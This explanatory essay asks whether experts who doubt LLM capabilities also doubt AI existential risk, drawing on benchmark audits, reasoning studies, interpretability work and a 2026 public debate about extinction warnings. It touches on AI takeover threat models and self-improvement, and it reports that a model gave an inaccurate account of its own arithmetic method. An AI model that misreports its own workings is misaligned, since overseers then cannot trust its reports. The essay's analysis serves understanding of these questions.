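# Whether doubt about AI's capabilities and doubt about its existential risk go together among experts

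## What are the two kinds of scepticism, and what would link them?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Experts' estimates of its probability range from near zero to near certainty. Experts also disagree about AI's capabilities, mostly those of large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that developers train first to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Some experts attribute these models' successes to pattern matching, meaning that the models reproduce or recombine regularities in their training data without reasoning or understanding. One might expect these experts to think the danger is exaggerated too, since a machine that cannot think seems unlikely to overpower humanity. Whether they do is an empirical question,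 and two prominent critics of LLMs give a reason to check.

Two people who doubt LLMs can still disagree about existential risk. In an interview with Hoffmann, *'Not on the Best Path'*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said that LLMs had reached a "point of diminishing returns", yet in July 2025, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he raised his estimate of the chance of doom to "maybe 3%". Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, also regards LLMs as a dead end on the way to human-like intelligence, but he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Marcus's 3% is far from a prediction of doom, and he has little patience with people who make one. But a 3% chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 240 million expected deaths,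 so his disagreement with LeCun is large.

### Doubt about capability

Capability scepticism is doubt that AI has, or will soon have, general abilities like those of humans. The usual name for an AI with such abilities is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning one that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. People often run together three claims under this heading:

- Current systems do not really reason. The columnist in TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* holds that an LLM cannot reason, has no memory and has no mental model of the world.
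- Current methods will not lead to AGI. LeCun told an audience in Paris in September 2026 that LLMs are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He proposes a different architecture, which builds an internal representation of its surroundings.
- No machine will reach AGI soon, or ever. The psychologist Steven Pinker comes near this position in an argument that the essayist Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, sets out to rebut. Pinker argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

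Doubt about AI's capabilities can concern today's models, current methods or any possible machine, and none of these doubts implies the next. Someone can deny that today's models reason and still think that more data and computing power will fix this. Someone else can grant that they reason to some extent and still expect progress to stall well short of AGI. LeCun doubts current methods, and he is trying to build the replacement himself. Far fewer arguments support the broader doubt about any machine. Doubting that AGI will come soon is also different from doubting that it will ever come. A person who expects AGI in 2070 has a reason to be calm about the next decade, but no particular reason to be calm about the century.

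Researchers also define AGI differently, which makes their views harder to compare. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who work in or study AI and defined AGI as AI that is better at STEM research than the best human scientists. This definition is demanding about research but lenient about other abilities, so a system could meet it and still be very bad at running a school. A respondent who calls AGI distant under Field's definition may call it close under another without changing any belief about AI itself.

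### Doubt about risk

Risk scepticism is the view that existential risk from AI is negligible or greatly overstated. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021) uses the term more broadly, to include people who doubt that the dangers are likely or severe, or that safety research is a practical use of resources. Someone who puts the risk at 10% but thinks research today is futile is a sceptic by his definition but not by the narrower one. Yampolskiy also uses the term "AI safety skeptic" for someone who accepts the risk but doubts that anyone can make AI safe, which is close to the opposite of a risk sceptic.

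Yampolskiy's vocabulary is not neutral either. He defines "denial" as doubt that contradicts a scientific consensus, and Field notes that he puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%. In a longer survey of the same topic, *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) distinguish deniers, who dismiss the danger, from sceptics, who grant some danger but doubt its extent. They then sort the objections by the type of mistaken thinking that each supposedly involves, which assumes from the start that the objections are wrong. The 2021 paper is still a useful catalogue of sceptics' arguments.

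Yampolskiy's scheme groups 35 objections under six headings: priorities, technical issues, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. Field condensed these headings into "priority", "technical" and "other" to label nine survey statements. The "technical" and "priority" labels do not separate doubts about capability from disagreements about values. Yampolskiy classes two doubts about capability as priority objections: that superintelligence is centuries away ("Too far") and that no obvious path leads from current AI to AGI. The technical objections include "we can always just turn it off" and the claim that a drive for self-preservation appears only if somebody programs it in. Those two concern control and motive, and a person can hold them about a machine of any ability.

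On a strict count, six of the 35 objections deny AI an ability or put it further in the future. These are the two priority objections just given and the claims that AI does not exist (it is only statistics), that superintelligence is impossible, that self-improvement is impossible, and that AI cannot generate novel plans. One or two more could arguably be added, such as the expectation of a slow takeoff. The great majority would still not count, including the objections that other problems matter more, that regulation will cope, that AI without a body cannot hurt anyone, and that most AI researchers are not worried.

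Some objections to existential risk even depend on the machine being very capable. One is that a superintelligence would be benevolent, because people supposedly became kinder as their cultures advanced. Another is that a system as clever as the pessimists fear would not make so basic a mistake as misreading what people want. Both objections become more reassuring as the machine gets smarter, so a risk sceptic who relies on them doesn't need capability scepticism and has some reason to reject it.

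Yampolskiy writes that people who think superintelligence is impossible will typically agree that it could do harm if it did exist, though he offers no data for this. If he is right, these people doubt the risk only because they doubt that superintelligence can be built, and they would have to reconsider the risk if somebody built one.

### What a p(doom) figure measures

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster. The figure means little without a time horizon. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a post in which Evan Hubinger, an employee of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. In *Munk AI debate*, a commentary on a public debate about AI in which LeCun took part, the writer also gives a figure above 10%, but for the next 50 years.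 If both figures were exactly 10% and the risk were the same in every decade, Hubinger's would compound to about 41% over 50 years, while the other would equal about 2% per decade, roughly a fifth of Hubinger's.

A quoted risk of extinction may also be conditional on AI reaching a certain level of capability. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the interviewer in NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?* that the heads of the leading AI companies put the chance of extinction at between 10% and 50% if they succeed in building superintelligence. A capability sceptic can accept that range and still have a low p(doom), because they think superintelligence is unlikely to be built. For example, someone who gives a dangerously capable AI a 10% chance of arriving this century, and a 20% chance of ending in disaster if it does, has a p(doom) from such an AI of 2%. A second person, who is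 90% sure that it will arrive but gives disaster only a 2% chance if it does, has a p(doom) of 1.8%. A survey that asked only for p(doom) would show the two in close agreement, even though they disagree sharply about how likely such an AI is and how dangerous it would be.

Experts' estimates also depend on what counts as doom. Even before he raised his estimate, Marcus thought a catastrophe likely but literal extinction extremely unlikely, because humans are resourceful, genetically diverse and spread across the planet. He would give a much higher probability on a questionnaire about "catastrophe" than on one about "extinction".

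### Four positions

Crossing the two kinds of doubt gives four positions.

| | Doubts the risk | Accepts the risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Doubts capability** | Doubts both: AI is too limited to threaten humanity. | Doubts capability only: today's AI is weak, but better methods may come, or people may hand great power to weak systems. |
| **Accepts capability** | Doubts risk only: very capable AI is coming, and people will be able to control it. | Accepts both: very capable AI is coming, and people may well fail to control it. |

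Pinker doubts both AI's capabilities and its existential risk, while Russell and the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving doubt neither. Russell puts AGI one to four years away in Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*. Irving (2026) puts the chance that everybody dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*.

The other two cells are harder to fill, partly because the lines between cells are a matter of choice. Marcus comes close to doubting only capability. In his 2025 scenario, a reckless owner had put a "not necessarily very smart" AI in charge of too much. If accepting the risk means putting it at 1% or more, his 3% qualifies; if the threshold is 5%, he doubts both. LeCun doubts both if the capability question is about LLMs. But *Munk AI debate* traces its disagreement with him mainly to his confidence that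 he knows, at least in outline, how to make a human-level AI that stays subservient. If the question is about any machine, he therefore doubts only the risk. Any claim about how many experts occupy a cell has to state which form of capability scepticism it uses and where it draws the line on risk.

### Three meanings of "linked"

Saying that the two kinds of scepticism are linked could mean that one logically supports the other, that experts who hold one tend to hold the other, or that a change in one causes a change in the other. Each claim needs different evidence, and it is easy to treat evidence for one as if it established another.

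Doubt about AI's capabilities logically supports doubt about its existential risk if it rules out something that a disaster would require. The TechCentral.ie columnist argues that an LLM lacks a mind and so cannot decide to wipe out humanity. To conclude that AI will not wipe out humanity, one must also assume that a disaster requires a machine that decides. The argument depends on whether that assumption is true, and the columnist names autonomous weapons and easier design of weapons of mass destruction as ways in which people might use AI to wipe out humanity. A survey cannot settle whether the inference is sound, because any number of experts might accept a bad inference or overlook a good one.

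Testing whether the two kinds of doubt are correlated requires a survey that asks the same people about both. The usual summary is the correlation coefficient, r, a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two answers rise and fall together across respondents. At 1 the answers lie on a rising straight line, at -1 they lie on a falling one, and at 0 they show no straight-line tendency. The sign depends on how the questions are worded. For example, doubt about AGI might correlate positively with agreement that "the risks are overstated" and negatively with p(doom), and both results would show that the two kinds of doubt go together.

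It is easy to read too much into a moderate correlation. Field drew connections between beliefs that correlated at r = 0.25 or above. Suppose doubt about capability and doubt about risk correlate at 0.25, both sets of answers follow a bell curve, and we split each set at its midpoint. About 58 respondents in 100 would then doubt both or accept both, compared with 50 if the answers were unrelated. The other 42 would hold one doubt without the other. Even at r = 0.5, a third would. With 111 respondents, a measured correlation of 0.25 is also compatible with a true value from about 0.07 to 0.42.

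A correlation also doesn't show what causes what. Doubt about capabilities may lead to doubt about risk, or a dislike of doom talk may make people more willing to believe that the technology is weak, or something else, such as a person's profession, friends or choice of papers to read, may lead to both.

To show that changing people's view of AI's capability changes their view of its risk, a researcher would need to change the first, hold everything else constant, and ask about the risk before and after, ideally with random assignment. Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short texts and asked for their views before and after, but the texts differed in their claims about danger as well as about AI's prospects, so the design cannot isolate the effect of a revised view of capability. Researchers could instead follow the same experts for years as AI improves, but this would be weaker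 evidence because other events in those years could also change their view of the risk. Marcus's estimate of the risk, for example, rose after he watched how Elon Musk's company xAI handled its model Grok, which he still regarded as a long way from AGI.

### Who counts as an expert

Studies of these beliefs draw on several populations. The largest is machine-learning researchers who have published at the field's conferences. Others are safety researchers, who work on keeping AI under control, and domain experts, who know a neighbouring subject such as biological or nuclear risk. Superforecasters, generalists selected for their accuracy on short-range questions, are not AI experts and serve as a comparison group. They have less of a professional stake in the answer than the experts do, but accuracy on questions that resolve within a year or two may not carry over to a question about the century.

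Surveys can set a low bar for who counts as an expert. Field invited people with a year of postgraduate experience in a machine-learning role or one peer-reviewed paper, and about two thirds of those who replied were academics. Yampolskiy objects that most such people are the wrong experts, because someone who knows all about cement does not necessarily know where to put the emergency exits. Marcus makes a similar complaint about the pessimists, who he thinks understand AI but have little idea how wars work or how one would actually kill everybody. Both complaints have some force, because judging existential risk involves understanding AI, how to control it and how resilient eight billion people would be, and nobody has a career's experience in all three.

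The correlation also depends on who is sampled. Safety researchers presumably chose the job partly because they already took the danger seriously, and they may also expect faster progress than other academics do. If so, the two beliefs will correlate when the groups are pooled, even if views on capability and risk are unrelated within each group.

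## Are AI successes only pattern matching on training data?

People who say that an LLM only matches patterns may mean any of four things:

- The model memorised the answer. Its training data contained the question, and it recites what it saw.
- The model depends on the surface of a problem. It succeeds with familiar wording and fails when somebody changes the numbers, adds a detail or makes the problem longer.
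- The model only interpolates. It can fill the gaps between examples it has seen but cannot go beyond them.
- The model does not understand. It learned from text, and text alone cannot teach what words are about.

Someone can accept some of these four claims without accepting them all. A model that has memorised nothing could still fail on an unusually worded question, and proving new theorems would not establish that a model understands anything. Experimenters can test the claims about memory and surface features fairly directly. The claim about interpolation is harder to test, and whether anyone can test the claim about understanding depends on what "understanding" means.

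### The stochastic parrot

The best-known version of the argument comes from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), which argues that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and something outside language, such as what the speaker wants to achieve, and text contains only one side of this relation. They illustrate the argument with an octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It becomes so good at predicting their replies that it cuts the cable and takes one person's place. The conversation goes well until a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never come across a stick or a bear and has no useful advice. Bender and Koller put a similar plea to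 GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and got fluent nonsense.

A year later, Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues (2021) introduced the slogan "stochastic parrots" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. A stochastic parrot strings words together according to how they combine in its training data, with an element of chance and no reference to meaning. *Six misconceptions about large language models*, by the psychologist Lin (2026), points out that this was only one part of a critique that also covered the models' scale, the origin of their data and the harms of human-like text. People later treated the slogan as a complete theory of what LLMs are.

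Lin objects to that later use. An LLM does predict one token (a word or part of one) at a time, both in its first training and in use, but this describes a method and sets no obvious limit on what it can achieve. Later training changes the same internal weights, and developers can then connect the model to tools. Lin's example is GeneGPT, which let a language model query genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while the best LLM without such tools scored 0.44. Looking things up is not reasoning, so the gain is little evidence about whether the model reasons. It does show that we can't infer a system's abilities from its training objective.

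### Memorised answers

*The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collects several definitions of memorisation. A model has memorised a passage exactly if, given the opening, it continues word for word, and approximately if the continuation differs by only a few edits. The counterfactual definition is closest to what a sceptic has in mind. Researchers compare a model trained on the passage with one that was not, and if only the first can reproduce it, they attribute this to memorisation. This requires training extra models, which is expensive for researchers and impossible for outsiders who want to check a commercial system.

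Xiong and colleagues also review what makes memorisation more likely. Larger models memorise more, and models rarely memorise text that appears only a few times. In one experiment, models trained on data with duplicates produced ten times as much memorised text as models trained on data without them. A famous public test is therefore close to the worst case for memorisation, because copies of its questions and answers are all over the internet.

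SWE-bench Verified was such a test, made up of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the code from before the repair, and hidden tests check its fix. Because the projects are public, so are the original fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit for contamination, which is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each problem, GPT-5 was given the official fix and had up to 15 turns to draw out details from the model being tested. Another model checked the worst cases to confirm that GPT-5 had not given the answer away, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the published examples.

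For some tasks, all three models reproduced the official fix or the exact wording of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash did so when GPT-5 gave it only the task's ID. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve fairly. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the bug report never explicitly asked for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning roughly which software version had introduced it.

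The audit proves that contamination happened, but OpenAI does not say how many problems were memorised or how much this raised scores. The audit also found errors that lower scores. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had failed to solve consistently, and judged 59.4% of them materially flawed, mostly because the hidden tests rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If a model that had never seen the benchmark failed all the flawed problems, it could score at most about 84%. The best published score, 80.9%, could come from a model that solves nearly every fair problem or from a weaker one that has memorised some answers.

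OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark, and the research organisation Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed". OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which the same method found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no complete fix. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Sceptics are right to distrust a high score on an old public test. But to extend this complaint to all of AI's successes, they would have to explain how models succeed on questions whose answers did not exist when the models were trained.

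### Changed wording and longer puzzles

A model that hasn't memorised whole answers could still depend on superficial features of a problem. School arithmetic is convenient for testing this because an experimenter can alter a question without making it harder. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that about five years ago OpenAI's researchers were elated when a model scored 55% on a set of grade-school word problems, on which children aged nine to twelve had scored 60%. By 2023 OpenAI's best model solved them easily, but that doesn't show whether it had learned arithmetic or only how to answer that test's questions.

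Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) tested this in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 of the word problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, though the strongest hardly changed. Adding an irrelevant detail had a larger effect. In one problem, a man picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are a bit smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the total, but several models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by up to 65 percentage points, and even o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, lost about 17.

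The kiwi result is good evidence that the models of 2024 relied on something like a rule that every number in a word problem should be used. But it does not cleanly separate them from people. In 1979, researchers in Grenoble told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, and most of the children worked out an age. We also cannot infer from 2024 scores how current models behave. A model that can settle an open problem in mathematics is probably less easily misled by an irrelevant detail, but hard problems and misleading ones test different abilities. Finding out whether the weakness persists requires running the altered problems on a current model.

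In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple (2025) varied the length of a problem instead. They gave reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 disks take 7 moves and 10 disks take 1,023. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero above a certain size. Near that size they also wrote less working, although they had room for more, and giving them the correct procedure barely helped. The researchers concluded that the models had no general method they could apply at any length.

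Alex Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a paper that names an AI model as co-author. He argued that the longest solutions did not fit within the models' output limits, and that the researchers had marked models down for not solving river-crossing puzzles that had no solution. He also reported that models could write a short program to solve a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi. Lawsen later said that he had meant the paper partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) reran the puzzles more carefully in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Once they removed the impossible river crossings, models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs of travellers. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models still had trouble at around 8 disks, even when the researchers let them work in stages.

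Part of the original finding therefore stands, but it can be explained without assuming that the models had no method. Suppose a solver knows the procedure perfectly, carries out each move correctly 99% of the time and never checks its work. It will solve the puzzle with 3 disks on 93% of attempts, with 8 disks on 8% of attempts and with 10 disks about once in 29,000 attempts. Its accuracy falls as sharply as a pure imitator's might. These models were weak at long, unaided execution, which matters to anyone who wants to leave a system alone with a week's work, but that weakness is poor evidence about whether the system has grasped the rule.

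### Problems that nobody had solved

The surest way to rule out a memorised answer is to pose a problem that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 such problems, all posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them from the 652 that remained open in August 2026. He picked those that seemed most difficult and interesting, and whose solutions would each merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced them. The model must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt at each problem, $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, only an offline library of older papers and some mathematical software.

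Epoch AI tested five models. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000. Astra disproved one conjecture in all six attempts and proved another in all four. It failed in all 172 attempts at the remaining 63 problems.

The five solutions cannot be memorised proofs, because no proofs existed when the models were trained. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks later progress, confirms that every model it had evaluated by the end of October had a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 or earlier, before anyone had solved any of the problems. By the end of October, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68, many of them in a single October release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. OpenAI's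 *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, an older set of very hard questions whose writers already know the answers. That is much higher than 3%, but it is weaker evidence against memorisation, because known answers can leak.

A sceptic can still argue that the models recombine techniques from papers in their training data and use Lean to check which combinations work. This argument has some merit. Lin describes several AI discoveries as the product of a search in which a model proposes candidates and an automatic checker rejects the bad ones, and he notes that this works best where a machine can score the results. But there are far too many possible proofs for blind guessing to work, so the model has to propose promising steps much more often than chance would. Luck also doesn't explain how Astra disproved the same conjecture in six out of six attempts.

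Mathematicians do not yet agree on how original the recombinations are. Quanta Magazine describes one AI solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and reports that related techniques solved other important problems within days. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #197*, mentions a later OpenAI paper that may go further than solving an existing problem and build new theory, although a dispute about which earlier work it should have cited casts doubt on that. In late 2026, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, Anthropic said that its models had found a new theoretical attack on mathematical problems used in encryption, though nobody can carry it out today. Anthropic is describing its own product, but the US National Security Agency took the AI companies' recent discoveries seriously enough to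 urge an encryption upgrade.

If "interpolation" means staying close to worked examples, the new proofs are strong evidence against the claim that AI systems only interpolate. If it also covers combining known ideas in ways that nobody had tried, the proofs are consistent with the claim, but most published mathematics would then be interpolation too. To make the claim testable, its defenders need to name in advance something that an interpolating system could not do.

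The 3% success rate probably understates what Astra can discover, because Epoch AI's test measures what it can both discover and formalise for $300. The formal proof can be extremely long. When an OpenAI model settled a well-known Erdős conjecture about distances between points, its proof ran to 18 pages, and a later translation into Lean took 1.2 million lines.

### Games without instructions

Unlike mathematical proofs, which draw on a large literature, the small turn-based games in ARC-AGI-3 require almost no prior knowledge. They come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and then reach it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports scores of both 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on games that the foundation keeps out of public view.

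The difference comes from what the model is allowed to keep between moves. In the foundation's Standard set-up, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. In the Provider Adapter set-up, it also keeps its hidden reasoning, and it compresses long histories so they still fit. OpenAI had argued for something similar two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With those features, its older model GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first under the official set-up.

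TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* correctly objects that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard set-up. It adds that Astra scored 96.7% with the richer memory even when the testers turned its reasoning effort off, well above its best result in the Standard set-up. When both models used the Standard set-up, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement between two models from the same company.

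The gap between Astra's two scores matters less to the question of pattern matching than it may seem. Neither set-up gives the model the rules of a game, and a system that could only repeat its training data would not come close to either score. Astra scored 62.7% when it had to decide for itself what to write down, and 99.9% when it could keep its earlier reasoning. Keeping that reasoning is much like a person remembering why they made their last move, which few people would call cheating.

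Astra also learned quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions they needed on each level. With the richer memory, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more trial and error than people, even when it succeeded. Astra's notes suggest it did this by inventing a shorthand for a game's objects and rules, and using it to plan several moves ahead.

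This result weakens the claim that LLMs cannot handle an unfamiliar task, but does not refute every form of it. Developers can train models on the public games and others like them, so the hidden games may have new rules but still resemble games the models have trained on. The games are also deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most real-world situations. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

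It is still uncertain how far these successes extend. Mathematics and games give a model clear signals of success, both in training and while it works, but many other tasks don't. Reviewing OpenAI's next model in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi wrote that it solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. That is one commentator's judgement, but it fits a sceptical view that the evidence doesn't rule out, that current methods produce reliable skill where a machine can check the answer and much less reliable skill where it can't. This view is far from "only pattern matching" and, unlike that phrase, predicts where models will fail.

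### Why "understanding" stays in dispute

Interpretability researchers look inside a model's network to see how it reaches its answers, which scores don't show. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that internal activity corresponding to "Texas", a word that wasn't in the prompt, helped produce the answer "Austin". When they replaced it with the activity for "California", the model answered "Sacramento". So the model had combined two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The researchers also found a shortcut that went directly from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route.

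The evidence from addition was equally mixed. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the rough size of the sum along one path, worked out the last digit along another using something like a memorised table of one-digit sums, and then combined the two. When the researchers asked how it had done this, it gave the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. That description was wrong, which supports the sceptics. But its actual method was a procedure that used memorised pieces, and most adults who add 36 and 59 also rely on having learned that 6 and 9 make 15. This evidence is limited, as Lindsey and colleagues say their technique gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is far weaker than the models that now prove theorems.

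Lin distinguishes two senses in which a model might understand what it is doing. Functional understanding is the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, and he thinks current models have a substantial amount of it in some areas. Human-like understanding involves a body, experience and a stable inner life, and he thinks they lack it. A critic and a defender of LLMs could accept both claims and agree on every test result, yet still give opposite answers when asked whether the models understand.

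Bender and Koller's argument can be read in either sense, and the evidence affects each reading differently. If it is a prediction that a system trained on text will fail when it meets something new, as the octopus fails with the bear, then AI successes on open problems and unfamiliar games count against it. This evidence isn't decisive, because today's models no longer learn from text alone. Developers also train them on images and reward them for correct answers, and when a model runs a program that crashes, the result gives it some contact with a world beyond its training text. Defenders of the argument could say that GPT-2 lacked exactly this kind of grounding.

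If the argument is instead that meaning requires intentions or experience, no test score can refute it. The philosopher John Searle argued this way in 1980. He imagined a man who follows a rulebook so well that his written Chinese passes for a native speaker's, and argued that the man still understands no Chinese. On this view, even perfect performance would not prove understanding. The position is coherent, but it is no longer a doubt about capability, since it implies nothing about what a machine will be able to do. An expert who says in a survey that LLMs "do not really understand" may hold this view and still expect them to outperform people at almost everything.

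## If AI only matches patterns, is it less dangerous?

Someone who believes that LLMs only match patterns can argue from this that AI poses little existential risk. The argument has four steps:

1. LLMs succeed only by reproducing or recombining patterns in their training data.
2. A system that works this way lacks general ability, or lacks goals of its own, or both.
3. An AI would need both general ability and goals of its own to cause an existential catastrophe.
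4. Therefore, the existential risk from AI is low.

AI's recent successes on unsolved mathematical problems and unfamiliar games count against the first step, at least in its strict form. Even if that step is true, the first three steps would show only that LLMs will not cause an existential catastrophe. Somebody might build an AI that isn't an LLM, so the conclusion about AI in general also requires the assumption that nobody will do so in the period under discussion.

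That makes four assumptions. If they are independent, a sceptic who is 90% sure of each should be only about 66% sure that all four hold. The risk might still be low if one of them is false, but this argument would no longer be a reason to think so.

### The argument in the September 2026 debate

Many people made parts of this argument in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger publicly agreed with him, as did Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, who wrote that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

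The computer scientist Cal Newport replied in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that agents built on LLMs cannot become superintelligent and create existential risk on their own, because LLMs' abilities are too limited and too "jagged", or uneven. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he adds an assumption about other kinds of AI. He writes that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or even whether it is possible, and that if it is, it is many key innovations away and making LLMs larger will not be nearly enough.

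The AI companies answer that their models will find those innovations by programming better versions of themselves. Newport dismisses this as an idea futurists have been peddling since the 1960s. But an idea's age is poor evidence against it, and a model doesn't have to be superintelligent to help design its successor. Newport could make a stronger objection, that a system which only recombines its training data will struggle to produce ideas nobody has had. That objection depends on the strict pattern-matching claim, which is harder to defend now than in 2024.

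Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, instead questioned the assumption about goals. He told the BBC that there is no real evidence that AI models will inevitably pursue aims that lead to people's deaths, according to Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të zhdukë njerëzimin*, an Albanian account of the interviews. Someone could agree with him and still expect AI to be extremely capable. If the translation is fair, his claim is also modest, since Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is far from calling extinction inevitable. It is a stronger objection to Yampolskiy, whose estimate is 99.99% according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

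Other critics complained that nobody had explained how the killing would happen. A former colleague of Coxon's at OpenAI told the BBC that the fear seemed exaggerated because it came without details or evidence. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the arguments "sci-fi" in Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*. Coxon admitted that specific scenarios are very difficult to convey. Pessimists often reply that a chess beginner can predict that a grandmaster will win, but not how. This is reasonable if AI would be that much more capable than people, but capability sceptics deny that it would, so they are entitled to ask how it would kill us.

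### Bender's objection

Although Emily Bender helped to coin "stochastic parrots", her recent public comments differ from the four-step argument. In May 2026 she described AI companies' warnings about their own products as "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", as Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports. She also thinks that today's tools have little in common with the thinking, feeling machines of science fiction, and that the term "AI" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026).

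During the September debate, Bender criticised how news coverage decided who counted as an expert. The science writer Philip Ball reports in Prospect that she complained that journalists believe people from the industry too readily, while ignoring critics or putting them in a "sceptics box". She and the sociologist Alex Hanna have told KQED that AI's boosters and its doomers are two sides of the same coin. Ball explains that both proclaim the technology's awesome power. In their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna (2026) presented Senator Bernie Sanders's panel on AI's existential threat as part of his "descent into doomerism".

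Anyone who doubts AI's power has good reason to doubt warnings that depend on that power. The two kinds of scepticism are therefore closely linked for dangers that come from AI being powerful, but not for the damage a weak system could do if it were used in an unsuitable setting.

Bender's suspicion of the companies' motives is a separate argument. A company that profits from its product seeming godlike is an unreliable source on how dangerous that product is. Its warnings therefore deserve less weight and other evidence is needed, but the warnings could still be true. The argument also applies less to someone who has just resigned. Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt and claimed that many senior people sound calmer in the press than they do in private.

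### Ability without goals, and goals without ability

A system can have general ability or goals of its own without having both. A chess program pursues checkmate in every game but can do nothing else. A machine that could answer any scientific question, but acted only when asked, would have great general ability and no goals of its own. Evidence that LLMs lack one is therefore not evidence that they lack the other. Similarly, if an AI proves new theorems, we learn something about its ability but almost nothing about what it would pursue if left alone.

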